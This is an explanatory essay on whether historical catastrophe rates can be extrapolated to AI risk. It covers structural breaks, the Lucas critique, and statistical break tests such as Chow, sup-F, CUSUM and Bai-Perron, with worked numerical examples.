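# Structural breaks and the limits of extrapolating historical catastrophe rates to AI

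## Base rates, stationarity and what a structural break is

Some people conclude from the rarity of catastrophes in recorded history that a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is improbable. "Catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which today would be more than 80 million people. This extrapolation is sound only if the process that produced past catastrophes still operates with the same probabilities. A structural break is a lasting change in such a process. People who reject the conclusion often argue that AI has caused or will cause a break, so that frequencies from before it no longer apply.

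The inference is appealing partly because there is so little else to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop on the subject, describes research on catastrophic AI risk as work under deep uncertainty with few precedents. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the definition above, so anyone who wants a frequency has to borrow one from wars, epidemics, extinctions or failed prophecies.

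*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the critics' remark that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but adds that this is only mild comfort because the past is a limited guide. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, starts from a similar observation. Religious prophets have predicted the end of humanity, and so have followers of Thomas Malthus (who expected population to outrun food) and people who feared nuclear war or climate change. None of these predictions has come true. Robins therefore cuts an estimate of the probability of AI doom, but only by a quarter, because the lesson is so broad. Robins also concedes a survivorship problem, since nobody would be around to count the case if one of the prophets had been right. This problem is serious for extinction but much milder for an event that kills 1% of humanity, because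 nearly everyone would survive to record it.

### Base rates and the assumption behind them

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a chosen set of past cases, called a reference class. Forecasters use it as a first estimate of the event's probability. A car insurer, for example, might start with all drivers in a city and then narrow the class by age or type of car.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, explains that the accuracy of such a forecast depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones. For a coin toss, the similarity is nearly perfect. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. The essay argues that extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution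 and deadly accidents are all uninformative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts far larger than any on record.

The data-generating process has to stay the same. Statisticians use this term for whatever in the world produces the observations, described as a probability model with parameters, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, even though the observations vary. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a review of how hydrologists deal with changing floods and storms, describes extremes in a stationary world as fluctuating inside a fixed envelope. Engineers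 have long relied on that envelope when they design for the "100-year flood", the flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year.

A base rate can mislead for two reasons, which people often confuse when arguing about AI. The forecaster may have chosen cases that never resembled the event in question, or the process behind suitable cases may have changed. Only the second is a structural break. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) shows how much the choice of cases can affect a base rate without any break. One of its questions is what share of existing species dies out because a superintelligent one has arrived. The comparisons include the large animals that vanished soon after humans reached their territory and the island birds lost to invasive mammals. The answers range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%, so even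 the averaging method changes the base rate by a factor of almost 13.

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that base rates remain useful even when a structural break has occurred or is suspected, because they help to identify what is actually new. The post observes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe on the 1% definition, so the mere arrival of another cannot raise the risk far above the historical rate. A technology could do so if it shared properties with the things that did cause catastrophes, such as a pathogen's ability to copy itself or an army's ability to coordinate. The post argues that AI has both properties. It puts the historical chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity at about 5% over 25 years, and estimates that AI adds 10 percentage points.

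This is a better argument than "it has never happened", though the premise about technology depends on how the post classifies its cases. The post takes its events from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters. It counts a war fought with industrial weapons as a war and does not list the weapons separately.

### Four kinds of break

*Tests for structural breaks in time-series data*, from the software company Stata, describes a structural break as an abrupt change in a time series, either in its mean or in another parameter of the process that produces it. For extrapolation, the definition also needs to require that the change lasts. A single terrible year that doesn't change the odds for the next year is an outlier, and the old record remains usable.

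"Another parameter" can mean several things. In an imaginary country, industrial accidents kill 100 people a year on average. The yearly figures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 10. The government worries about years with more than 140 deaths. After year 50, the process changes in one of four ways.

| What changes after year 50 | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of a year above 140 deaths |
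|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 1 in about 32,000 |
| Level | 120 | 10 | 1 in 44 |
| Slope | Rises by 2 each year | 10 around the rising average | 1 in 44 by year 60, 1 in 2 by year 70 |
| Variability | 100 | 20 | 1 in 44 |
| Tail | 100 | 10 | 1 in about 320 |

A change in level and a change in variability have exactly the same effect on the bad years here, though only the first would show up in a ten-year average. (Forecasters call a change in level a location shift.)

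The last row shows a change in the tail, the part of a probability distribution that covers the largest and rarest events. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom replaces the bell curve, scaled to keep the same average and standard deviation. Ordinary years bunch slightly closer to 100, and years above 140 become about a hundred times as frequent. Even so, there is a 91% chance that none of the next thirty years will be above 140. This makes it hard to extrapolate from catastrophe records, because the events that matter lie in the tail and the records consist mostly of ordinary years.

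Real series also change more in some respects than in others. According to research that Slater and colleagues review, extreme rainfall worldwide has increased more markedly in frequency than in magnitude. A planner who tracked only the size of the largest storms would have underestimated the change.

### Luck, trends and changes in record-keeping

A quiet stretch, or a violent one, can occur with no change in the process at all. The standard way to work out how often is the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Its formula for a quiet stretch is

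P(no event in T years) = exp(−rate × T).

The rate here is the expected number of catastrophes per year, which can only be inferred from counts. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* derives a rate of roughly 0.02 per year from 11 catastrophes since 1500. Even if that rate has not changed since 1500, the probability of a 50-year period with no catastrophe is exp(−0.02 × 50) = exp(−1), or about 0.37.

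The model is a simplification, and the same post contains a reason to doubt it. Famine weakens populations before epidemics reach them, and political turmoil sets off both. If catastrophes cluster like this, the gaps between clusters are longer. At the same average rate, quiet half-centuries would be more common than the formula implies, and a calm period would be even weaker evidence of a break.

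Hydrologists have faced this problem even with far better data. Many studies reported that rainfall around the Mediterranean had declined since the 1960s, and some attributed the decline to human influence on the climate. Researchers then recovered and checked measurements going back to the mid-19th century. Slater and colleagues report that the recent decline falls within the range of ordinary variation in that longer record.

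A gradual trend violates stationarity but need not involve a break. If accident deaths rise by 2 a year for a century, the average keeps changing but the slope stays constant, so a forecaster who has estimated the slope can keep using it. A break occurs only if the slope changes. The causes of abrupt changes, such as the filling of a reservoir, are often easier to identify than those of slow ones, where changes in climate and land cover overlap.

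Whether a rate has a trend may also depend on the unit it is measured in. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate per doubling of world economic output rather than per year. Output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so a process with a constant rate per doubling would produce many more catastrophes per decade now than in the Middle Ages. The post reports no sign of this in the data so far but does not analyze the question in detail. The choice of unit matters for AI because two people looking at the same events could disagree about whether there has been a break if one measures the rate per year and the other measures it against economic or technological change.

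An apparent break may also reflect only a change in measurement. The long rainfall series for England and Wales shows winters becoming wetter, a trend absent from reconstructions of the same winters. Early 19th-century winters were colder and snowier, and the non-standard gauges used before the mid-1860s missed some of the snow, so the early totals are too low. Lists of catastrophes have a similar defect. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds that the rate appears to jump in every category in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines show this pattern, though better technology should have made them rarer. The paper attributes the jumps to reporting bias, with chroniclers and historians missing more of the earlier events.

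### Two ways to be wrong

Chance variation can look like a break or hide one, so a statistical test for a break can err in two ways. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test indicates a change when there is none; researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. With a fixed amount of data, lowering the false alarm rate also lowers power. Noise in the data lowers power too. Slater and colleagues note that a plausible trend could take centuries to detect in some rainfall and river records. If a test finds no break in a short record, it may have had too little power to detect one.

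Bayesian methods treat probabilities as degrees of belief. The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. In an example from Robins, the prior for AI doom is 30.63%, built up from answers to a list of separate questions. Robins gives the run of failed doomsday predictions a Bayes factor of 0.75, meaning that this evidence is three-quarters as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. Robins multiplies the prior by 0.75 and gets 23.0%, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, which gives 24.9%. This error matters much less than the choice of 0.75, which is a judgment about how far the old record still applies.

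That judgment can go wrong in two ways. A forecaster can keep using a historical rate after the process has changed, and so underestimate the danger if the risk has risen or overestimate it if the risk has fallen. A forecaster can also discard a record that still holds, which replaces data with guesswork even though it may look cautious. Slater and colleagues cite a growing literature in which models that allow for change make estimates more uncertain when fitted to short series. They see value in such models mainly where there is good reason to suspect a physically plausible and predictable cause of change. In the case of AI, people disagree about whether critics of the historical record or its defenders should have to supply that reason.

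Several kinds of evidence help show which error is more dangerous. Economic theory explains how a change of rules can invalidate statistics gathered under the old ones. Statistical tests and forecasters' track records indicate how often people notice a break soon enough. Counts of disasters and wars, along with Bayesian calculations, show how much can be inferred from a few centuries of rare events. Macroeconomists before the 2008 financial crisis and engineers who design for floods both had to decide how far to rely on an old record. For AI itself, the evidence includes measurements of capability and computing power and records of incidents, though whether a break in capability would imply a break in the catastrophe rate is a separate question.

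## The Lucas critique and why a change of rules can invalidate past statistics

Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticized the way governments used statistics to choose policies. Economists estimated equations from past data, such as one for how much of an extra dollar of income households spend, and used them to predict the effects of a proposed policy. Lucas's objection, now called the Lucas critique, was that the equations describe how people behaved while they expected the old policy. If people know that the policy has changed, they behave differently, and the equations that describe their behavior change too.

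In the approach Lucas criticized, the economy moves from one period to the next according to

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x the policy instruments (such as tax rates), e the random shocks, and θ the parameters that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, economists varied x and held θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ is the rule by which the government sets x. A change of rule alters θ as well as x, but the old method accounted only for the change in x. Adopting a policy can therefore cause a structural break in the data series that economists used to recommend it.

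### The Phillips curve example

The Phillips curve is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the large economic models of Lucas's day implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. A simplified economy shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that, in percent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

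Inflation averages 2%, people expect 2%, and actual inflation varies a little from year to year. An economist who ignores expectations sees unemployment of 6.5% in years with 1% inflation, 6% in years with 2% and 5.5% in years with 3%. A regression, which fits a line to such data, gives a perfect fit with unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The economist tells the government that 6% inflation would cut unemployment from 6% to 4%.

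| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted by the regression | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| People adjust halfway | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| People adjust fully | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Sudden return to the old policy | 2% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

The advice works for a year. Once people expect 6% inflation, the gain disappears, and if the government then returns to 2%, unemployment rises to 8% until expectations come down. A regression on data from the new regime would give unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation, which has the same slope as the old line but is 2 points higher. Another century of data from the old regime would not have helped, because the old estimate was already exact. Lucas stresses that the problem is the difference between the true relation before the change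 and the true relation after it.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level, so they have to guess how much of a price rise reflects demand for what they sell. Surprise inflation raises output in proportion to τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2. If an erratic government then triples σ², the fraction falls to 1/4, and surprise inflation has half its previous effect on output.

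### How large the error can be, and in which direction

Lucas also looked at a tax credit for business investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming every tax change was permanent. But governments use these credits temporarily to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end next year will hurry to invest now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect on investment that the permanent-change method implies. In the most extreme case, the ratio was about 7.

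Lucas's example of household spending shows that an equation fitted to past data can either underestimate or overestimate the effect of a new policy. A government announces a yearly supplement to someone's income. The old equation infers long-run income from past income, but the person knows what the future payments will be. Suppose the person discounts the future by 5% a year and, in estimating long-run income, gives each year half the weight of the year after it. By Lucas's formula, if the supplement grows by 2% a year, the old equation eventually predicts about 61% of the true increase in spending. If the supplement shrinks by 2% a year, the equation eventually predicts about 141%. An economist could not tell from past spending data which error to expect.

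Lucas thought past statistics could still be useful for short-term forecasting. Forecasters in the 1970s rarely used data from before 1947, and when their equations had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted the equations to compensate. He thought these habits worked well because parameters usually drift slowly enough for recent data to remain a good guide to the next few quarters. The mistake was to treat success at short-term forecasting as evidence that the same model could predict the effects of a new policy.

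### Lucas's remedy

The remedy is to model what stays fixed when the policy changes. In the Phillips curve model, one parameter reflects how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more today and less tomorrow. Lucas expected such facts about technology and preferences to be reasonably stable. An economist who knows them can work out how people would respond to a rule that no government has tried, provided people understand it. Lucas thought no model could predict how people would respond to unannounced and arbitrary policies.

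The obvious objection to this remedy is that preferences and technology change too. Lucas concedes in a footnote that technological change also makes parameters drift. Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at two Federal Reserve Banks, tested the objection on models from the literature. They found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable than simpler, better-fitting models that relied on past data alone. This doesn't refute the remedy in principle, since the less stable models may have described preferences badly. But it does mean that parameters economists call "deep" can't be assumed to stay constant. The remedy looks least promising when the change is technological, as it is with AI.

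### Tests of the critique

Almost every macroeconomist accepts the logic of the Lucas critique, but evidence that the effect matters in practice has been much harder to find. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that the apparent support vanished when it discounted models with questionable specifications.

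Many of the studies behind this verdict tested for what economists call super exogeneity. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, describes a well-known case in which Carlo Favero and David Hendry found a break in the rule governing Britain's money supply. If people look ahead, their demand for money should also have changed, because it depends on the inflation they expect. But a single equation for money demand fit the whole period, so Favero and Hendry concluded that people did not form expectations in the way Lucas assumed. Farmer points out other explanations, such as that people might fall back on rules of thumb after a change of regime and learn the new rule only slowly.

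The test may also be too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique matters by construction and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. If that is right, many of the negative results that Ericsson and Irons collected would be expected whether or not the critique is important.

Rudebusch (2002) offered a different explanation in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead, using parameters estimated from US data. Each simulation ran for 30 years under one Federal Reserve rule and then 30 years under another. The rule changes were close to those that other researchers had found in the historical record. In one, the central bank raises interest rates by 1.1 points for each point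 of inflation before the change and by 2.1 points afterwards. Rudebusch then fitted a model without expectations, the kind Lucas had warned against, to the simulated data and tested whether its parameters had changed at the known date of the rule change.

A test with a false alarm rate of 5% reported a break in 6% of samples in the median case and in 15.8% at most. Each figure comes from 5,000 samples. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the detection rate reached 45% in one case but was usually far lower. So the test almost always missed a real break, much as in Lindé's study. Rudebusch argues that there was little to find because the average parameters barely differed before and after the change. He also considers Lindé's simulated economy unrealistic.

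In Rudebusch's inflation equation, one measure of how long a shock persists ranges from 0.72 to 0.90 across the policy rules in one of the models. Rudebusch calls this variation modest, and it is for a forecast of the next quarter. But it can matter much more for the total effect of a shock over time. If output stays at its normal level, that effect is proportional to 1 / (1 − persistence), which is about 3.6 when persistence is 0.72 and 10 when it is 0.90. The differences are much smaller in the full model, where the central bank reacts to the shock.

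Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a flaw in the usual tests that affects both sides of this dispute. The tests work properly only if the random errors are equally variable before and after the policy change. When the Federal Reserve became tougher on inflation around 1980, the US economy also became less volatile, and this change in variability can hide a change in the other parameters. After correcting for it, they found the critique relevant in both their simulations and US data.

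Later research leans the same way, at least for the Phillips curve. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) lists half a dozen studies that found a modern version of the curve had flattened or otherwise changed. Such a change could have many causes, but *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) discusses the interpretation that policy itself caused the flattening. When a central bank reliably counteracts inflation, the data contain few episodes in which a booming economy pushes prices up, so the estimated slope shrinks. On this interpretation, the flattening is the kind of change the Lucas critique predicts, even though the formal tests struggled to detect it.

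Economists still use an old argument to defend analyzing small policy changes with past data. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) acknowledges that its method for comparing policies is open to Lucas's objection, but cites earlier work arguing that a modest departure from usual policy is safe to analyze because the public would take a long time to notice it. Rudebusch warns, however, that a model that has survived past policy shifts may not be suitable for shifts outside historical experience.

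### Catastrophe rates and the precautions behind them

Lucas's argument about economic policy also applies to catastrophe rates, although the numbers above don't. A historical catastrophe rate reflects both the dangers people faced and what they did about them, which depended on the dangers they expected. For instance, the LessWrong estimate of roughly 0.02 catastrophes per year since 1500 includes the effects of whatever quarantines, grain reserves and treaties existed at the time, so the rate could be different under different measures.

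Suppose a technology creates 1,000 dangerous situations a year and precautions stop 99% of them, leaving 10 accidents. A new version doubles the number of dangerous situations. If precautions stay the same, there will be 20 accidents. If alarmed operators stop 99.8% of the dangerous situations, there will be 4. If operators trust the new version and stop only 98%, there will be 40. The record of 10 accidents a year is consistent with all three outcomes. A long calm can encourage people to take more risks, so even a safe record is not enough to predict whether accidents will rise or fall.

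Lucas's argument applies to some historical records more than others. The frequency of large asteroid impacts does not depend on people's expectations, so the argument gives no reason to distrust that record. Wars are the opposite, because governments decide whether to fight partly by guessing what other governments will do. Epidemics fall somewhere between, because their spread depends partly on the pathogen's biology and partly on what people expect and how they act on it. Catastrophes caused by AI would probably be closer to wars than to asteroid impacts, because developers, users and governments all adjust their behavior to the risks they perceive.

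Lucas's argument implies that precautions are likely to change along with the danger, which could make the catastrophe rate rise or fall. It doesn't show that AI will raise the rate. The claim that AI will do so because it is a powerful technology is about the danger itself and needs its own evidence. Replacing the old rate with a new number requires specifying which precautions will change and by how much.

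Those who rely on the historical record can reply that people have been through large changes of technology before. If the catastrophe rate stayed steady through industrialization and the invention of nuclear weapons, that would be some evidence that precautions tend to keep up with dangers. But Vansteenberghe, drawing on earlier econometric work, notes that while data can refute the claim that a relation survived past changes, the claim that it will survive future ones remains a conjecture. How reassuring the record is depends on how closely the arrival of AI resembles those earlier changes.

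Lucas expected people to respond at once to a change that a government announces and explains, but only gradually to one they have to discover for themselves. If the dangers from AI grow before people recognize them, the catastrophe rate could rise for some years and then fall as people take precautions. The historical rate might then be far too low as an estimate for the next decade, but roughly right when averaged over the next century.

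## Statistical tests for a break in a time series

Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect a break when the rules change, but only data can show whether one has occurred. Most tests compare how well two models fit the same series, one with constant parameters and one whose parameters change at some date. The second model always fits at least as well because it has more parameters to adjust, so the tests check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

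### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The researcher picks a date m and fits the model three times: to the whole series, to the observations up to m, and to the observations after m. The sum of squared residuals (SSR) measures how badly each version fits. With n observations and k parameters, the test statistic is

F(m) = [(SSR_whole − SSR_before − SSR_after) / k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (n − 2k)].

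The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator is the noise that remains after the split. If only the average can change and the standard deviation σ is known, the formula reduces to

statistic = (difference between the averages)² / [σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the date.

Suppose a series has 40 yearly observations with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of the last 20 is 0.8 higher than the average of the first 20. The statistic is 0.64 / (1/20 + 1/20) = 6.4. If there is no break, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a researcher who named year 20 before seeing the data can report a break.

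The result does not confirm that the break happened in year 20. Boldea and Hall warn that a significant statistic at a chosen date may reflect a change at a different one. In *Lectures on Structural Change*, Zivot (2003) simulated 200 observations whose level jumps after the 100th. The Chow statistic was 377 at the right date, but 13 at observation 50 and 11 at observation 150 were also highly significant. An analyst who tested only observation 50, perhaps because a law took effect then, would have credited the law with a jump that came 50 observations later.

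### The penalty for searching over dates

Researchers seldom know the date of a break in advance. Hansen (1992) notes that they often plot the data, find where the series seems to change and run the Chow test there. This invalidates the 3.84 threshold, because they have picked a date that makes the statistic large. Choosing a date from history may not help either. Economists "know" that the 1974 oil shock slowed the economy because a slowdown followed it. Hansen argues that they chose 1974 after an informal look at the data, so the ordinary test can no longer show whether the shock had an effect.

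Richard Quandt suggested an honest version of the search in 1960: calculate F(m) for every candidate date and use the largest value,

sup F = the maximum of F(m) for m between 0.15n and 0.85n.

"Sup" is short for supremum, which here means the maximum. Few people used this test for three decades because nobody knew how large the maximum would be by chance. Several econometricians worked out its distribution around 1990, and Donald Andrews published a table of thresholds in 1993. The table contained an error. For models with eight parameters, the false alarm rate was 8.4% instead of the intended 5%. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, replaced the table with one based on ten times as many simulations. The 5% threshold for a single parameter is now 8.68, slightly below the 8.85 that Zivot took from the old table.

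The threshold depends on how many dates the researcher was willing to consider.

| Dates considered | 5% threshold | Difference between the halves needed in the 40-year example |
|---|---|---|
| Year 20 only, named beforehand | 3.84 | 0.62 |
| Middle fifth of the record | 6.40 | 0.80 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 0.93 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 0.99 |

For the same data, the test statistic of 6.4 in the example is therefore good evidence of a break if the researcher named the date in advance, borderline if the search covered only the middle fifth of the record, and insufficient if it covered the usual 70%, where 6.4 is below even the 10% threshold of 7.12.

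The higher threshold applies even to someone who runs only one test if they chose the date by looking at a chart, because they have already searched across dates by eye. If the 40-year series has no break and someone picks the most break-like date in the middle 70%, the statistic will exceed 3.84 roughly 30% of the time. An analyst might see a chart of AI incidents bend in late 2022 and test for a break at the release of ChatGPT. But the analyst could have found a plausible cause for a bend in most other years too, such as the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The 3.84 threshold would be appropriate only if the analyst had committed to November 2022 before looking at the series, or tested that date on a separate series.

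Searching for the break date also reduces the test's power. If the true difference between the halves is 0.8, the statistic at year 20 exceeds 3.84 in 72% of samples but exceeds 8.68 in only 34%. The power of the full search is somewhat higher than 34% because it can also detect the break at a neighboring date. An observed difference of 0.8 is significant with 24 observations if the date was fixed beforehand, but requires about 55 if it was not.

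### Monitoring with CUSUM

The sup-F test looks back over a finished record. People who follow a series as it grows would like an earlier warning. Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed a method suited to this in 1975, the CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum). At each date the analyst fits the model to the data so far, predicts the next observation and divides the prediction error by its standard deviation. For a model with only an average, the scaled error is

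w(t) = [y(t) − average of the first t − 1 observations] / [σ × √(1 + 1/(t − 1))],

and CUSUM(t) is the sum of these errors up to time t. Without a break, positive and negative errors tend to cancel and the sum wanders around zero. After a rise in the level, most errors are positive and the sum climbs toward a boundary. Crossing it counts as a detection.

In the 40-year example, a true rise of 0.8 after year 20 produces an average error of 0.8 in year 21. The running average then moves toward the new level, so the average error shrinks to 0.41 by year 40. The sum of the errors reaches about 11 by then, while the usual 5% boundary for a record of this length has widened to 17.8. CUSUM would therefore usually miss a break that the Chow test, given the right date, would detect 72% of the time. That boundary applies to a single record of fixed length. Monitoring indefinitely requires a wider one,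 because every new observation is another chance of a false alarm.

CUSUM can also miss some breaks. Hansen explains that it essentially detects changes in the intercept, the constant term of a regression. If the effect of oil prices on output triples, but oil prices rise about as often as they fall, the errors grow in both directions and still cancel in the sum. A companion test sums the squared errors instead. It detects changes in variance but has little power against changes in the coefficients.

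Standard software also offers a test that compares each new observation with its forecast, without adding the errors up. *Asymptotic analysis of the 1-step recursive Chow test (and variants)* (Whitby, 2013) studies a version based on the largest of the resulting test statistics. This version has useful power against breaks in the mean and the variance, but also against single outliers, so it is good for detecting many kinds of change but poor for judging whether a change has lasted.

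### Several breaks: the Bai-Perron procedure

A long record may contain more than one break, and a test designed for a single break can miss them. Suppose a series has 60 observations with a standard deviation of 1 around an average that is 0 for the first 20, 0.8 for the next 20 and 0 for the last 20. Any single split leaves at least one part that mixes high and low periods. The best single split gives a test statistic of 2.1, calculated from the averages alone, and allowing two breaks improves the fit four times as much.

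Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron solved this problem in 1998. In its simplest form, their model is

y(t) = δ(j) + u(t), for t between T(j − 1) + 1 and T(j),

where δ(j) is the average in period j, the T's are the break dates and u(t) is noise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set a minimum length for each period, usually 15% of the record. This leaves room for at most five breaks.
2. For each number of breaks, find the dates that make the total SSR smallest.
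3. Test "no breaks" against one or more. If the test finds nothing, treat the series as stable.
4. Otherwise, keep the break already found, look for the best additional break inside each of the resulting periods and test whether it improves the fit enough. Repeat until a test finds nothing or the maximum is reached.

For the second step, a computer can calculate the SSR of each possible unbroken stretch of observations once and then find the best combination, as Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. Forty observations contain only 820 such stretches, although there are 575,757 ways to place five breaks among them if periods can have any length.

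They also describe a simpler approach that finds breaks one at a time. With enough data, a one-break model fitted to a series with several breaks will locate the break that most improves the fit, and the researcher can then look for the next. This does not hold for breaks in a linear trend, so the approach is risky for any series whose growth rate may have changed more than once.

Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% significance level for each test when looking for up to five breaks. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, which five tests at 5% each could far exceed. The stricter level raises the threshold at every step. For a single parameter, the sup-F threshold rises from 8.68 to 12.16, and the halves in the 40-year example would have to differ by 1.10 to reach it.

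### When the tables mislead

All the thresholds above assume that the variability of the data stays roughly constant when the coefficients don't break. Many economic series violate this assumption. Boldea and Hall mention the fall in the US economy's variability in the 1980s and a possible rise during the financial crisis that began in 2008.

A change in variance can produce a false break in the average because averages over a noisy stretch vary more. Suppose the true average never changes, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 for the last six of 40 observations. The Chow test uses one standard deviation for the whole series, so it underestimates how far the average of those six can stray by chance. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, a test at the date of the change will detect a break in the average about 30% of the time.

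Changing variance can also hide a real break, as Lubik and Surico found in tests of the Lucas critique. Hansen examined whether the persistence of US output growth, meaning how strongly growth in one year carries over to the next, was stable between 1889 and 1987. The estimates were −0.12 before 1930, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947 and 0.05 afterwards, yet a test for stability did not reject a constant value. Hansen then simulated histories in which persistence did change. A test with a 10% false alarm rate detected the change in 30% of samples. When the variance changed as well, it detected the change in only 11%, barely above the false alarm rate, so failing to find a break in almost a century of annual data was very weak evidence that persistence had been stable.

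Boldea and Hall recommend calculating the thresholds from the data with a bootstrap, which generates artificial series resembling the real one. The researcher fits the model without breaks, multiplies each residual at random by +1 or −1, and adds the results back to the fitted values. The artificial series has no break in its coefficients, but its noisy periods are as noisy as the real ones because each residual stays at its own date. The researcher calculates the sup-F statistic for 400 or 1,000 such series and uses the value that only 5% or 1% of them exceed as the threshold. Boldea and Hall advise doing this even when the tables should be valid, because the bootstrap works better in small samples.

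Using a bootstrap instead of a published table of critical values can change whether a test finds a break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-parameter forecasting equation for US output on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72 in Andrews's table. The table implied a 0.8% probability of a result this large without a break, but the bootstrap put that probability at 10.6%.

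Boldea and Hall note that nobody has yet proved that the bootstrap works for several breaks when errors are correlated over time. Such correlation is a serious problem in flood records, where long runs of wet or dry years can be mistaken for breaks.

Standard break tests can also raise too many false alarms when a model has many parameters. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal Break Tests for Large Linear Time Series Models*, simulated regressions with nine explanatory variables, 250 observations and no break. The standard test, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, reported a break more than 40% of the time. Their robust test, which corrects for the number of parameters and for subtler kinds of dependence over time, reported one 11 to 13% of the time. With 500 observations, the rates fell to 16 to 18% for the standard test and about 5% for the robust test. In one set of simulations with a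 medium-sized break, however, the robust test detected the break about 60% of the time, compared with over 90% for the standard test, partly because the standard test rejects too often.

Gupta and Seo then applied both tests to the relation between oil prices and US output from 1949 to 2019, which economists have long suspected of changing. The standard test found instability in almost every version of the relation. The robust test found a break at the 5% level in 10 of 12 versions for the full period, but found none in 5 of the 12 from 1981 onward. One of those 5 used monthly industrial production and counted only oil price rises that exceeded the previous year's peak. For that version, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no break was 55% under the robust test and practically zero under the standard test.

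### Breaks near the end of the record

The tests are weakest for the latest observations, which matter most for judging whether an old rate still applies. In the 40-year example, the statistic depends on when the break occurs.

| Observations after the break | Statistic if the averages differ by 0.8 | Difference needed if the date was named | Difference needed if the middle 70% was searched |
|---|---|---|---|
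| 20 | 6.4 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.18 | Outside the search |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.98 | Outside the search |

A longer history barely helps to detect a recent break. With three observations after the break, increasing the number before it from 37 to 1,000 raises the statistic only from 1.8 to 1.9. The old average is then known almost exactly, but the new one is still estimated from only three observations.

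The usual search does not cover the last 15% of the record. Researchers trim both ends because estimates from a handful of observations are so erratic that they would often produce the largest statistic by chance. Searching closer to the ends would require a higher threshold, which would make breaks in the middle harder to find. The threshold is already higher for a search of the middle 90% than for the middle 70%, and it grows without limit as the search approaches the ends. Boldea and Hall suggest that newer methods, which penalize each additional break instead of testing for it, may suit researchers interested in the edges of a sample.

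Chow's test for a break in a short final period is valid only under strict assumptions, including normally distributed errors. *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) describes an alternative that compares the final period with earlier periods of the same length. To test the last three years, for example, a researcher measures how badly the model fits them and every earlier run of three consecutive years. The share of earlier runs that the model fits at least as badly serves as the probability of a fit this poor if there was no break. The method works even when the final period is a single observation.

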